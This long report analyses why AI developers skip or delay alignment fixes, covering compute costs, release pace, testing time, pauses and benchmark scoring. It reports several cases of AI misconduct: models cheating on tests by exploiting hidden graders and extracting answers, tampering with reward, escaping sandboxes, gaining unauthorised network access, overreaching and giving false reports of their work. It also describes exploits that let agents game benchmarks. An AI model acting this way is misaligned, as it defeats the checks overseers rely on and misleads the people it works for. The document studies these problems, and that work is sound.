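A frontier RL run is harder to price, so this estimate rests on several assumptions. Epoch AI, a research group, reports that OpenAI committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026. Suppose half of this goes to research and training, as in 2025, and 9.6% of that half, or $2.4 billion, goes to final runs, as in 2024. If the year's main flagship takes a quarter of the $2.4 billion, and RL takes a quarter of the flagship's share, the RL run would cost $150 million. At $2.74 per H100 per hour,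 that would pay for 100,000 H100s for about 23 days.

The table assumes that a corrective stage is 5% as large as this RL run. It compares each cost with Anthropic's revenue of $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, since OpenAI hasn't published comparable accounts.

| Work | Estimated cost | Share of quarterly revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak search, at $2.74 an hour | $0.6 million | 0.004% |
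| Corrective stage, method already known | $7.5 million | 0.04% |
| Corrective stage, with experiments at Olmo 3's ratio | $83–107 million | 0.5–0.6% |
| Repeating the whole RL run | $150 million | 0.9% |

None of these sums would threaten a company of this size, but the larger ones can change a release decision. In the invented example with demanding customers, an alignment stage with a 70% chance of working was worth $119 million to the developer. Delay and lost capability cost $75 million, leaving $44 million for computing, which easily covers a $7.5 million stage. Repeating the RL run would bring the total cost to $225 million, so the developer would release the model as it was, even if the repeat were certain to work. If computing were free, the developer would make the repair. Compute cost is therefore a weak explanation for skipping a short stage that the developer already knows how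 to run, but a much better one for not repeating the RL run or developing a new method.

These are costs for a single release. If a repaired grader also improved the next three models, the developer could reasonably count only part of the $150 million toward the first release.

### How scarce chips are inside the companies

Rental prices understate the cost if a developer can't get more chips. Anthropic's finances suggest that it was short of chips in 2026. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company went from an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter to an operating loss of $567 million in the third. Anthropic blamed the loss mainly on computing it had bought under short-term contracts. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss* (2026) explains that the company usually books capacity 12 to 18 months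 ahead, but demand exceeded what it had booked. The Tribune's *Anthropic revenue surges 1,127% to USD 17 billion in Q3* (2026) reports that the short-term purchases came to $5 billion, about half the size of the quarter's bill for computing and infrastructure, and that Anthropic expects to rely on them more in the near term.

The rental market was tight as well. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) found that providers had sold out of chips for immediate hire, and that the price of a one-year H100 contract had risen from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 by March 2026. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* reports that rents for the newer H200 had risen 160% since January, and that even the six-year-old A100 had become more expensive. A company that finds a fault three weeks before a launch has to rent any extra chips it needs at short notice.

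When chips are this scarce, a company that uses them for extra training and checking has to give up another use for them. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic earned about $6.80 in revenue for every dollar it spent on serving paying customers. Taking $150 million of computing away from those customers could therefore cost it up to $1 billion in sales. That is the worst case, because Anthropic would more likely take the chips from research, and the customers it turned away might have paid less than average.

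The same accounts contain evidence against a severe shortage. The third-quarter loss included $2 billion in non-cash charges for matching employees' donations. Without those charges, Anthropic would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion. Its adjusted operating profit rose slightly from the previous quarter, although the margin fell from 19% to 15%. Anthropic could also afford price cuts and discounts that reduced its revenue by about $600 million between the two quarters, four times the estimated cost of repeating an RL run.

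Anthropic could also have moved chips from other work, since it treats its computing as one shared pool. Of its $8.9 billion compute bill in the first half of the year, less than a third went to serving customers, and at least $5.9 billion went to training, research and the company's own use of Claude. Repeating the RL run in the example would use about 2.5% of that $5.9 billion, and the small corrective stage would use 0.13%. According to another Epoch AI analysis, the five best-resourced developers together probably used less than half of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025. There were more chips elsewhere for a company willing to pay enough, although other customers were already using many of them.

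Spending on compute has also grown so quickly that the amounts developers gave up last year now look small. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* (2026) estimates that Anthropic's compute spending is growing fourfold each year and OpenAI's threefold. If compute is the main obstacle to repairs, developers should leave out fewer of them as more chips become free. A larger supply doesn't necessarily free any chips, though, because RL runs and customer demand are growing too.

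An older case suggests that shortages of time and compute affect more than alignment training. In its analysis of GPT-5, Epoch AI judged that OpenAI could have put more compute into the model's post-training in 2025, but probably chose not to because of strong market pressure. That training would have made the model more capable. If a company leaves out training that would help it sell a model, leaving out an alignment stage isn't good evidence that it cares little about alignment.

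### The figures that developers withhold

Denain and Wu's method shows how much a single unpublished figure can matter. They estimate the cost of a training run as

cost = *F* × *w* / (*v* × *u* × 3600)

where *F* is the number of arithmetic operations in the run, *w* the hourly rent of a chip, *v* its peak number of operations per second, and *u* the fraction of that peak the run achieves. RL has a low *u* because producing text uses chips inefficiently. For an invented RL run of 10²⁵ operations on H100s at $2.74 an hour, the cost would be $38 million if *u* were 20% and $154 million if it were 5%. Denain and Wu use that range in their main text, but their appendix uses 1% to 10%. At 1%, the same run would cost $770 million.

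Commercial developers seldom publish *F* or *u* for their RL runs, the size of their alignment stages, how many attempts failed, or how many versions they had to test. OpenAI has given the hours for its jailbreak search, but not for the training that made GPT-5.6 harder to jailbreak or for the monitoring of Astra. Anthropic's filing gives its total compute bill, but not how it decides the split between training, research and customers. Older runs are a poor substitute because, Epoch AI thinks, RL has probably become much more efficient since o1 and o3. Epoch also describes the public data on scaling RL as thin.

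The most useful missing figure is the cost of a specific repair that a developer considered and rejected. In the hypothetical release decision, the answer changes if computing costs more than $44 million. A short corrective stage would probably cost less than that, and a repeated RL run more, but outsiders don't know which of the two Sol would have needed in July 2026.

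## Release dates, testing time and delays

OpenAI could have afforded a short corrective stage for GPT-5.6 Sol, but it would have had to make time for it. Sol was the company's flagship for only eight weeks before GPT-6 Astra replaced it, and a three-week stage would have taken more than a third of that period.

### The pace of releases in 2026

The table lists the main 2026 releases discussed so far and a few others. The last column gives the time since a related release by the same developer.

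| Date | Release | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Early February | Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) and GPT-5.3-Codex (OpenAI), on the same day | – |
| April | Claude Opus 4.7 | About ten weeks after Opus 4.6 |
| May | Claude Opus 4.8 | 41 days after Opus 4.7 |
| June | Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Within a month of Opus 4.8 |
| 26 June | GPT-5.6, limited preview | – |
| 9 July | GPT-5.6, general release | 13 days after the preview |
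| July | Claude Opus 5 | The month after Fable 5 |
| Early September | Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 | Two to three months after Fable 5 |
| 2 September | Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | – |
| 3 September | GPT-6 Astra | 56 days after GPT-5.6 |
| October to 18 November | Four Gemini 4 models | All within about seven weeks |
| 5 November | GPT-6 Cyber, for vetted customers only | Nine weeks after Astra |
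| 9 November | Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 | About ten weeks after Fable 5.1 |

CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* gives the date for GPT-6 Cyber, a model for finding and exploiting security flaws. The Gemini 4 releases may have been even closer together. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a partisan source, puts the first in mid-October.

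Developers work on several models at once, so the time between two launches is a poor measure of how long either model spent in training. A model released six weeks after the last one may have had more than six weeks of training, testing and retraining. Anthropic was already running RL on Mythos Preview in February, the month it released Opus 4.6, and OpenAI was already training Astra in July, when it released Sol to the public. In *Claude Opus 4.8*, thezvi writes that the gaps have shrunk mostly because developers now release small improvements that they would once have skipped.

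Launches on the same day or in the same week are better evidence that developers watch each other's dates. In February, Opus 4.6 led the coding benchmark Terminal-Bench 2.0 for about 20 minutes before GPT-5.3-Codex beat it. Both models were already finished, so the rivalry more clearly affected when they were announced than how they were trained.

### Leaving the repair to the next version

Short gaps between releases also make delaying a model less useful. If the next model will include the fix, holding back the current one protects customers only until the next one arrives.

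In the invented example with demanding customers, the fault would cost the developer $170 million, and a stage with a 70% chance of fixing it would cost $80 million. Suppose the $170 million builds up evenly over 26 weeks. If a repaired successor arrives after six weeks, the fault will have cost only $39 million. The stage would then save about $27 million on average, which is less than it costs, so the developer releases the model as it is. Delaying the release to run the stage would save money only if the successor were more than about 17 weeks away.

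But the successor has to contain the repair. If each new version had only a one-in-four chance of fixing the fault, the fault would last four versions on average, or 24 weeks. The stage would then be worth about $110 million, and the developer should wait.

In 2026, Opus 4.8 and GPT-6 Astra fixed some of their predecessors' faults, but Sol and GPT-6.2 Astra made others worse. The calculation also leaves out customers who stay on the old version, and a disaster could happen in the first week.

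A fast pace can create faults as well as leave them in place. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that by spring 2026 the company was producing RL environments, the tasks and graders used in training, faster than it could check them. A person had to judge each environment that the automated checks flagged, and reward hacks and configuration errors accumulated faster than staff could remove them. Reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms, which left flawed environments in training for longer. This is unusually direct testimony that speed made reward hacking worse, but it concerns the production of training tasks, and Anthropic did not blame a launch date.

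### Complaints about testing time

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI's staff and outside testers had days for testing that had once taken months, citing eight people familiar with the process. The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* summarises the comparison as six months for GPT-4 and days for o3. The newspaper's sources said OpenAI wanted to keep pace with Meta, Google and xAI. METR also described its time with o3 as short.

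One former employee criticised OpenAI for testing checkpoints, which are versions of a model still in development. OpenAI replied that these were nearly identical to the final models. Johannes Heidecke, who then led its safety systems, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. OpenAI also said that automating tests had saved time.

Axios heard similar complaints in July 2026. Some testers had only days to test a model, down from weeks. Several testers often had to share one connection to the model, and they reached its usage cap before they could finish a large test. Lawrence Chan, who used to work at METR, attributed these problems to companies giving access voluntarily. "You have to stay on their good side," he said. This dependence might also discourage testers from complaining in public.

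Anthropic used to test its models for dangerous capabilities every three months. Anthropic (2026) says the company extended the interval to six months in 2024 to avoid rushed, lower-quality work.

All of this testimony is about testing, which doesn't show how much alignment training a model received. A developer could test a model for only three days after months of alignment training, or spend months testing without correcting anything. Neither The Decoder nor Axios quotes anyone who saw a developer drop a planned alignment stage to meet a launch date. Employees may have seen this and kept quiet, but for now the claim that it happened is an inference from the schedule.

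METR (2026) tested OpenAI's Sol with access to the final model, a version without its usual guardrails and the model's raw reasoning. On 26 June, the day the preview began, METR reported that Sol's detected cheating rate was higher than that of any public model it had tested in the same way. OpenAI had the right to review the report, but METR says this changed none of its conclusions. OpenAI already knew about the cheating when it released Sol to everyone 13 days later, although a longer test might have measured it more precisely.

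METR found it reassuring that the misbehaviour was so easy to see, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice something worse. It said it could be more worried about a later model that misbehaved much less, since that model might have learned to avoid detection. This is a reason not to rush a correction, as well as a reason not to skip it.

Outside testers have since gained better access at OpenAI. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire would examine its models and safeguards on site.

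### When developers did wait

Developers also delayed work several times in 2026 for reasons of safety or security.

| When | What the developer delayed | For how long | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | Anthropic, the RL run for Mythos Preview | Three days of training, which it undid | Reward hacking during training |
| April | Anthropic, changes to its RL environments | About a month | Reward hacks, configuration errors and accidental training on the model's reasoning |
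| June and July | OpenAI, general release of GPT-5.6 | 13 days | A request from the US government |
| After the July incident | OpenAI, RL on models meant for release | Two weeks | The Hugging Face incident |
| August | OpenAI, its largest planned RL run | Until 28 August | The incident and Astra's hacking ability |
| August | Anthropic, higher-risk RL environments | Several weeks | Its own models' break-ins during tests |
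| September | OpenAI, training and testing of its most capable models | 11 days | A model in training got round a network block |
| October | OpenAI, GPT-6.1 Astra | Release cancelled | Overreach and false reports in internal tests |
| November | Anthropic, pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks | Precaution, with no incident |

After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI first stopped its most advanced models from running in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that the company then reviewed each kind of work separately before allowing it to resume. OpenAI paused RL for two weeks on the models it was preparing for release. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that smaller training runs and tests continued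 during the pause.

OpenAI also had a security reason to slow down. On 7 August it determined that Astra might reach the Critical level for cybersecurity, the highest in the Preparedness Framework, its rules for managing severe risks. A model at that level can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person directing each step. OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release while it strengthened its protections. It restarted the large RL run on 28 August but was still holding back some smaller experimental runs in September.

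OpenAI used some of this period to extend its alignment training, and began applying its main techniques at more stages of RL on its most capable models. The work included better graders for unsafe behaviour, training models to be honest about what they had done, and measures to keep them from exploiting graders and tools. Similar changes might have helped Sol, and this time the company was willing to delay its largest RL run until it had more evidence of alignment.

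OpenAI said the security work had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". Its expanded monitoring also used roughly 20% as much computing as the model use it covered. Heath (2026), in *Will Anthropic slow down?*, thought investors would probably have reacted strongly if OpenAI had been a listed company. Astra still came out only 56 days after Sol, despite a two-week pause in training.

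Anthropic's position changed within weeks. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that in mid-August Anthropic argued it would not need to pause work on its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its latest risk report. On 31 August it disclosed that it had paused higher-risk RL environments for several weeks after its models gained unauthorised access to outside systems. Most RL had resumed by then. Anthropic released Fable 5.1 at about the same time, but *Anthropic has some alignment problems* suggests that it had finished training a while earlier. If so, the pause probably didn't delay its launch.

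Anthropic went further in November, when Amodei announced that the company had delayed the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January to improve its security and alignment. Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that no safety incident prompted the pretraining delay and that Anthropic would extend it if progress was unsatisfactory. The company used the time to move staff to security work and fix over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.

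Amodei called six weeks a "very substantial" delay, because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. That makes it the best evidence that competition does not always prevent waiting. But Anthropic had released Fable 5.2 three weeks before the announcement, so it had a new product to sell during the delay.

### What made a delay acceptable

The limited preview of GPT-5.6 is close to a natural experiment because the delay came from a government request rather than OpenAI's own schedule. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) says the company showed officials its plans and the models' capabilities before the launch. At their request, it began with a small group of partners and told the government who they were.

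OpenAI therefore had 13 extra days before general release to work on Sol's overreach, which it had already disclosed. It spent the preview testing and strengthening its safeguards with expert organisations and partners, and described the whole period before general release as its most extensive evaluation yet. Sol still overreached when OpenAI released it. The time may have been too short for retraining, especially if the fix needed a new RL run. But the choice also fits the earlier evidence that OpenAI ranked dangerous misuse above overreach.

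Most of the later delays followed an incident in which a model reached systems it should not have. A source told Axios that the Hugging Face incident had changed how AI companies thought about building larger models safely (*OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks*, 2026). In September, OpenAI stopped its most capable models for 11 days after a model in training exploited an error in the company's network settings and gained limited internet access, according to ITHome's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*.

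Ordinary reward hacking had delayed training at Anthropic months before any of these incidents. In February, Mythos Preview began writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code comments, even on tasks where nobody had mentioned a reviewer. It also exploited a reward for honesty by adding too many caveats. Anthropic returned to a version of the model from three days earlier and changed the training environments that had produced these habits.

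If the run had cost as much per day as the $150 million, 23-day RL run estimated earlier, three days would have cost about $20 million. The repair was this cheap because Anthropic noticed the fault while training was under way, whereas with Claude 3.7 Sonnet it noticed only late in training. *Anthropic has some alignment problems* points out that such habits have so far developed gradually, so a company that monitors training continuously can roll it back before they take hold. A habit that appeared suddenly would be harder to undo this way.

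The April freeze was a larger correction. Anthropic rebuilt the software that runs its RL environments and asked the owners of each environment to test it. It flagged over 10% of the environments in its main training mix for problems such as reward hacking, broken tasks and misconfiguration, and readmitted them only after they were repaired. The freeze applied to changes to the environments, and Anthropic did not say that the freeze delayed a launch. It released Opus 4.7 in April and Opus 4.8 in May.

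An experiment helps explain why a company would spend a month on what might look like a quality problem. Anthropic deliberately trained an Opus-class model on 80 real environments that models had exploited or could exploit. In simulations, the model broke out of its sandbox, attacked other companies' systems and tampered with its own reward. The model Anthropic started from and several of its public models did not misbehave to the same degree. Anthropic concluded that substantial reward hacking in training can lead a model to take harmful actions to complete a task.

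Reward hacking is hard to separate from the incidents. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports that both companies named their RL environments as a source of the problem. Developers had tolerated similar cheating for over a year, but this time other companies suffered the consequences.

No developer is publicly known to have postponed a launch just because a model gamed coding tests. The closest case is GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI cancelled over unrequested actions and inaccurate reports, but that was three months after the Hugging Face incident. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, welcomed the summer's pauses but told Nolan that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of "ad hoc decisions to slow down".

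### What the safety frameworks say about rivals

Both companies have written rules that might make their decisions more predictable, and both sets of rules take competitors into account. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its requirements if another leading developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly and judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promised to keep its safeguards "at a level more protective".

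Fortune (2025) reported that critics objected to the clause. The conditions are demanding as written, but OpenAI decides whether it has met them. The announcement requirement is the most useful condition because it would let outsiders see when the company had relaxed a safeguard.

In May 2026, OpenAI still described the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks (OpenAI, 2026). By August it was rewriting the document, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), so the clause may change. OpenAI has also begun to require stronger evidence of alignment throughout training. ITHome reports that the company acknowledged in *Managing frontier AI risk* that such measures slow its releases.

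Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that in February 2026 Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause, whatever its rivals did, if it could not make a sufficiently capable model safe. One executive saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, which defends the change, notes that Anthropic had always been free to revise the policy and had warned that it might do so if other developers made no similar commitments.

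The July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* explains in full why Anthropic makes its commitments depend on what its competitors are doing. It argues that if one developer paused while others continued with weak protections, the most careless companies would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. In the table, a "highly capable" model is one that can fully replace the company's researchers at a competitive cost or is linked to a dramatic acceleration of AI progress.

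| Situation | Anthropic's commitment |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has a highly capable model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no rival is close | Delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead |
| Every rival with such a model, or close to one, has strong safety measures | Match or exceed those measures, and delay until it can |
| A rival has a better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar cost | Make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |

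The policy does not promise to delay when a rival with weak or unknown safeguards is close behind, which is also when competitive pressure should be strongest. Anthropic says it would still strongly consider pausing in such cases, and its November delay shows that it can act without a binding rule. But the company has also said that "you can't do safety from second place", a remark included in a list of criticisms that thezvi discusses in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*.

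These commitments may now be relevant. Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026) reports that Anthropic told investors on 10 November that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated research, based on what it expected from future models. A day earlier, it had judged that Mythos 5.2 itself did not meet the threshold, though it was uncertain. METR, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), considers it plausible that the company's July models had already crossed it. Whether Anthropic must delay anything still depends on what it knows about its rivals' models and safeguards, which those companies largely keep secret.

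Both frameworks deal with severe or catastrophic harm. A model that special-cases a unit test or overstates its progress would normally fall outside them, so a developer can release it without relaxing their requirements.

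## How benchmarks reward or penalise over-optimization

Since the safety frameworks don't cover ordinary cheating on tasks, outside pressure to fix it has to come from customers, testers and benchmarks. A developer that trains its model to stop cheating loses points on a benchmark that accepts cheats as successes, but can gain points on one that counts them as failures. The score affects the model indirectly, by changing what the developer wants from the next training run.

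### One set of runs, three scores

METR measures what AI agents can do by their time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% horizon as the length of task at which a model should succeed half the time. Length here means how long the task takes a human expert, so a two-hour horizon describes the difficulty of the work and not how long the model can run. METR pays professionals to do most of the tasks, then has the model attempt each one six times and fits a logistic curve to the results. The curve can be written as

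*P*(*t*) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)ᵇ)

where *P*(*t*) is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time *t*, *h* is the horizon, and *b* sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is one half.

Language models and keyword searches flag runs that may involve cheating. Several people then review those runs, and METR normally scores a confirmed cheat as a failure.

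Suppose a model makes ten attempts at 16-hour tasks. It solves two honestly, fails three and cheats in the other five. The developer then adds an alignment stage that stops the cheating, and one of those five attempts now succeeds honestly. The model's success rate depends on how the tester treated the cheats.

| Treatment of cheats | Before the stage | After the stage |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as successes | 70% | 30% |
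| Drop them | 40% | 30% |
| Count them as failures | 20% | 30% |

The extra alignment training made the model more honest and slightly more capable, but its score rises only under the strict rule. Excluding cheated attempts still penalises the training here, because those attempts were on the tasks that were hardest for the model, and removing them raises the score it had before the training.

### METR's results for o3 and GPT-5.6 Sol

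This choice mattered less in 2025. OpenAI's system card for o3 summarises an early test in which METR found attempted cheating in about 1% of all runs, though o3 successfully tampered with the scoring in 5 of 24 runs of a task that asked it to speed up an operation on a chip. With successful cheats scored as zero, o3's time horizon was about an hour and a half.

o3's cheating wasn't always the result of misunderstanding the user. After o3 produced one plan to cheat, METR asked it ten times whether the plan followed the user's intention, and the answer was "no" every time. o3 also cheated in 14 of 20 attempts at a task described as helping scientists with research that had real consequences, although METR thought the description was obviously contrived.

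By June 2026, a model's result could depend entirely on how evaluators treated cheating. When METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol, the model put exploits in its intermediate submissions to learn about a task's hidden tests. In another task, it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer.

| Treatment of Sol's cheats | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
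| Drop them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | – |

METR does not consider any of these figures a robust measurement of Sol's capabilities. The upper end of the middle interval is about five and a half years of full-time work, because excluding the attempts in which Sol cheated left no data for several of the longest and most informative tasks. METR already treats any horizon above 16 hours as unreliable, and The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it* reports that only five of the 228 tasks are that long.

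Sol's ranking against other models also depends on which figure is used. At 11.3 hours it is roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6, as Transformer points out, and behind Claude Mythos Preview, which reached at least 16 hours. At 270 hours it would be far ahead of both. The highest figure is the least believable, because METR doubted that Sol was significantly beyond the best existing models, given its other benchmark scores and the long-term trend. The lowest may somewhat understate Sol's ability, since it might have been able to solve some of those tasks without cheating.

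One gap in METR's strict rule is that it only affects the cheats that reviewers catch. If they catch a fraction *d*, a cheat still scores 1 − *d* points on average, so cheating raises the model's expected score on hard tasks, as it did in the arithmetic game. With 80% detection, those are the tasks that the model would otherwise solve less than 20% of the time. METR's detection was far from complete in 2025. When it compared two detection methods on an older Claude model, one missed two of the five cheats found in all, and the other missed one.

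The strict rule removes most of the reward for cheating, but its other gap is that an honest admission of failure scores zero, the same as a cheat that reviewers catch. To make cheating on an impossible task score worse on average than giving up, a tester would have to deduct more than (1 − *d*)/*d* points for each cheat it caught, where *d* is the detection rate. At 80% detection, the deduction would have to exceed a quarter of a point.

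### Paying for longer answers

A model can be over-optimized for a benchmark without breaking any rules. HealthBench, OpenAI's test of how well models answer health questions, awards points for things that a good answer should include, so a longer answer has more chances to score. OpenAI acknowledges that long answers can raise scores on tests like this without making the model more useful or safer.

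OpenAI therefore reports a second score that adjusts for length. For the main version of HealthBench, the formula is

adjusted score = raw score − 2.99 × (length − 2,000) / 500

with length in characters. An answer under 2,000 characters gets a small bonus.

| Model | Average length | Raw score | Adjusted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,904 | 63.1 | 57.7 |
| GPT-5.1 | 4,222 | 64.2 | 50.9 |
| GPT-5.2 | 2,645 | 60.7 | 56.8 |
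| GPT-5.4 | 2,275 | 55.7 | 54.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 2,313 | 58.4 | 56.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1,764 | 55.6 | 57.0 |

GPT-5.1's raw score is 1.1 points higher than GPT-5's. But its answers are about 45% longer, and the length adjustment lowers its score by 13.3 points and GPT-5's by 5.4, leaving GPT-5.1 6.8 points behind. GPT-5 would still come out ahead with any deduction above 0.42 points per 500 characters, about a seventh of the one OpenAI uses. Sol has the lowest raw score of the six but the second-highest adjusted score.

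This reversal occurs on only one of four versions of the test. On the other three, GPT-5.1 already trailed GPT-5 before any adjustment. OpenAI also thinks the main version is close to the point where noise hides real differences between its best models, so the 1.1-point lead may mean nothing.

The models themselves have given shorter answers since GPT-5.1, as one would expect if OpenAI had stopped rewarding length. But OpenAI doesn't attribute the change to the adjusted score. Shorter answers also cost less to produce, and many users prefer them. The adjusted score can also be gamed, since a model can score higher by leaving out a useful warning if the warning would earn fewer points than the length penalty would subtract.

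### Choosing what to enter

A developer can also climb a ranking by choosing selectively what to submit, without changing how it trains its main model. The best-documented case involves Chatbot Arena, also known in 2025 as LMArena. Visitors to the site enter a request, compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into ratings that account for each opponent's strength.

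*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) studied about two million of these contests and found that the Arena let a few companies test several unreleased versions privately and publish only the best result. Meta tested 27 versions in the run-up to its Llama 4 release in April 2025, and Google tested 10 between January and March. The study found no private tests by academic groups.

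Picking the best of many results raises a rating even if all the versions are equally good. Singh and colleagues entered the same model twice under different names, and it received ratings of 1,069 and 1,052, with four other models in between. Each rating had a margin of error of about 20 points, which implies a standard error of about 10. The best of 27 equally good entries would score about two standard errors, or 20 points, above their true level by luck alone. Real differences between versions increase the gain. Two versions of a larger model, both candidates for release, scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models between them.

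Many of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes on the Arena, so they had an interest in the outcome, but the experiment with identical models is still hard to dispute.

Meta entered an experimental version of its Llama 4 Maverick model, tuned for conversation, which came second on the leaderboard. The version that the public could download came 32nd, according to Skila AI. Yann LeCun, who was leaving his post as Meta's chief AI scientist, later told the Financial Times that the results had been "fudged a little bit". According to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*, he explained that the team had used different models for different benchmarks.

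The private tests show only that companies were selective about what they submitted, but that selection can still affect customers, because a company with several finished candidates may well release the one that won the most votes. The Maverick entry is stronger evidence that the ranking led a developer to adjust a model, because Meta must have done some extra tuning to produce it. That tuning seems to have been meant to please voters rather than to correct a fault, and the version Meta released for public download was a different one.

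It is less clear whether companies trained their main models for the Arena. Google and OpenAI had the data to do so, since each received about a fifth of all the requests that visitors typed in. Singh and colleagues fine-tuned a model with the same amount of training each time but a growing share of Arena data. As that share rose from zero to 70%, the model's win rate on a test closely resembling the Arena rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with little benefit on other tasks. So training on Arena data would raise a model's ranking, but the experiment doesn't establish that Google, OpenAI or Meta did this.

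### Points for guessing

The argument that accuracy-only scoring rewards guessing applies to nearly every well-known benchmark. Kalai and colleagues examined ten and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, gives some credit, but its scale may score "I don't know" below a fair answer that includes made-up claims. The nine include SWE-bench, which uses tests to check a model's fixes for real software bugs. An agent that admits it can't find the bug gets the same zero as one that submits nonsense.

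They propose putting a confidence target *t* in the instructions. The model should answer only if it is more than *t* sure, and a wrong answer costs *t*/(1 − *t*) points. If its chance of being right is *q*, answering is worth

*q* − (1 − *q*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

which is positive only when *q* is above *t*. With a target of 90%, a mistake costs nine points. A model that is 80% sure then expects to lose a point by answering and nothing by abstaining, whereas under ordinary scoring it would expect to gain 0.8 points by answering. Stating the target matters because a model can't be equally well suited to several hidden penalties, but it can learn to follow whichever one the question gives.

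Kalai and colleagues contrast guessing with a trivial fault, starting too many answers with "Certainly". A developer can remove that habit with one dedicated test because the habit hardly affects any other score, whereas guessing raises the score on almost every major test.

This argument is about incentives and doesn't document what any developer did in training. OpenAI's own training of GPT-5, released a month before the paper, partly contradicts it. OpenAI rewarded the model for admitting that it couldn't finish a task, although most benchmarks still gave no points for that.

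Confident errors remain common. In the tests reported in *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), models hedged 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their right ones, and 40.2% of their unhedged answers were wrong. When models answered questions that left out something essential, such as which person was meant, they first mentioned the gap or stated their assumption in only 5.7% of cases. These results would follow if benchmarks had taught models to guess, but also if developers had tried to teach caution and largely failed.

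### Auditing the benchmarks

Agent benchmarks have worse flaws than failing to reward caution. In *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) built an automated auditor called BenchJack and ran it on ten popular agent benchmarks, covering programming, web browsing and the use of desktop and command-line software. BenchJack was limited to each benchmark's official procedure and to actions a model could take during a normal test. It achieved near-perfect scores on nine of the ten without solving a single task, and found 219 separate flaws. Some benchmarks left the answers where an agent could find them, and others let the agent alter its reported test results.

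BenchJack was built to look for exploits, so its audit shows which exploits a benchmark could reward, not how often ordinary models cheat. A few published scores do seem to have benefited from cheating. Wang and colleagues cite a coding model, IQuest-Coder-V1, whose developers claimed 81.4% on SWE-bench. The model got roughly a quarter of its correct answers by copying fixes from the project's history. Without those answers, its score would have been about 61%, or higher if it could have solved some of those tasks honestly. This doesn't establish whether the model's training encouraged it to cheat on the test.

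The flaws can often be fixed. Wang and colleagues repeatedly attacked and patched four benchmarks with sound basic designs, reducing the share of exploitable tasks from nearly all to under 10%. On two of the benchmarks, three rounds or fewer removed every exploit that BenchJack could find.

Some developers have begun checking benchmarks for loopholes themselves. The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026), from the coding-AI company Poolside, discloses that all four agent benchmarks it used were open to cheating, through leaked project histories or web searches for the solutions. Poolside removed the leaked histories, offered its fixes to the benchmarks' maintainers and found no significant cheating in its own runs. It changed how it tested its models and reported the results, but didn't report any resulting change in training.

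Benchmark designers can also publish the cheating they find. *OWE-Bench* (2026), a test of long engineering projects, releases a list of every deliberate exploit attempt found in its audited leaderboard runs, with the reward each run received. Language models read every run, and people check each finding by hand. An attempt counts even if the agent later reverses it or a safeguard blocks it. The designers judge agents by their commands and never require a confession in the written reasoning, because models reveal very different amounts of their reasoning. This is sensible, since a test that relied on confessions would favour the models that disclose least. The list leaves out false claims of success, which the designers record separately.

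All of this helps buyers see when a high score is fake. It also means that an alignment stage that stops a model from copying answers lowers its score only on unpatched benchmarks, where copying still earns points.

### Competition for a good safety record

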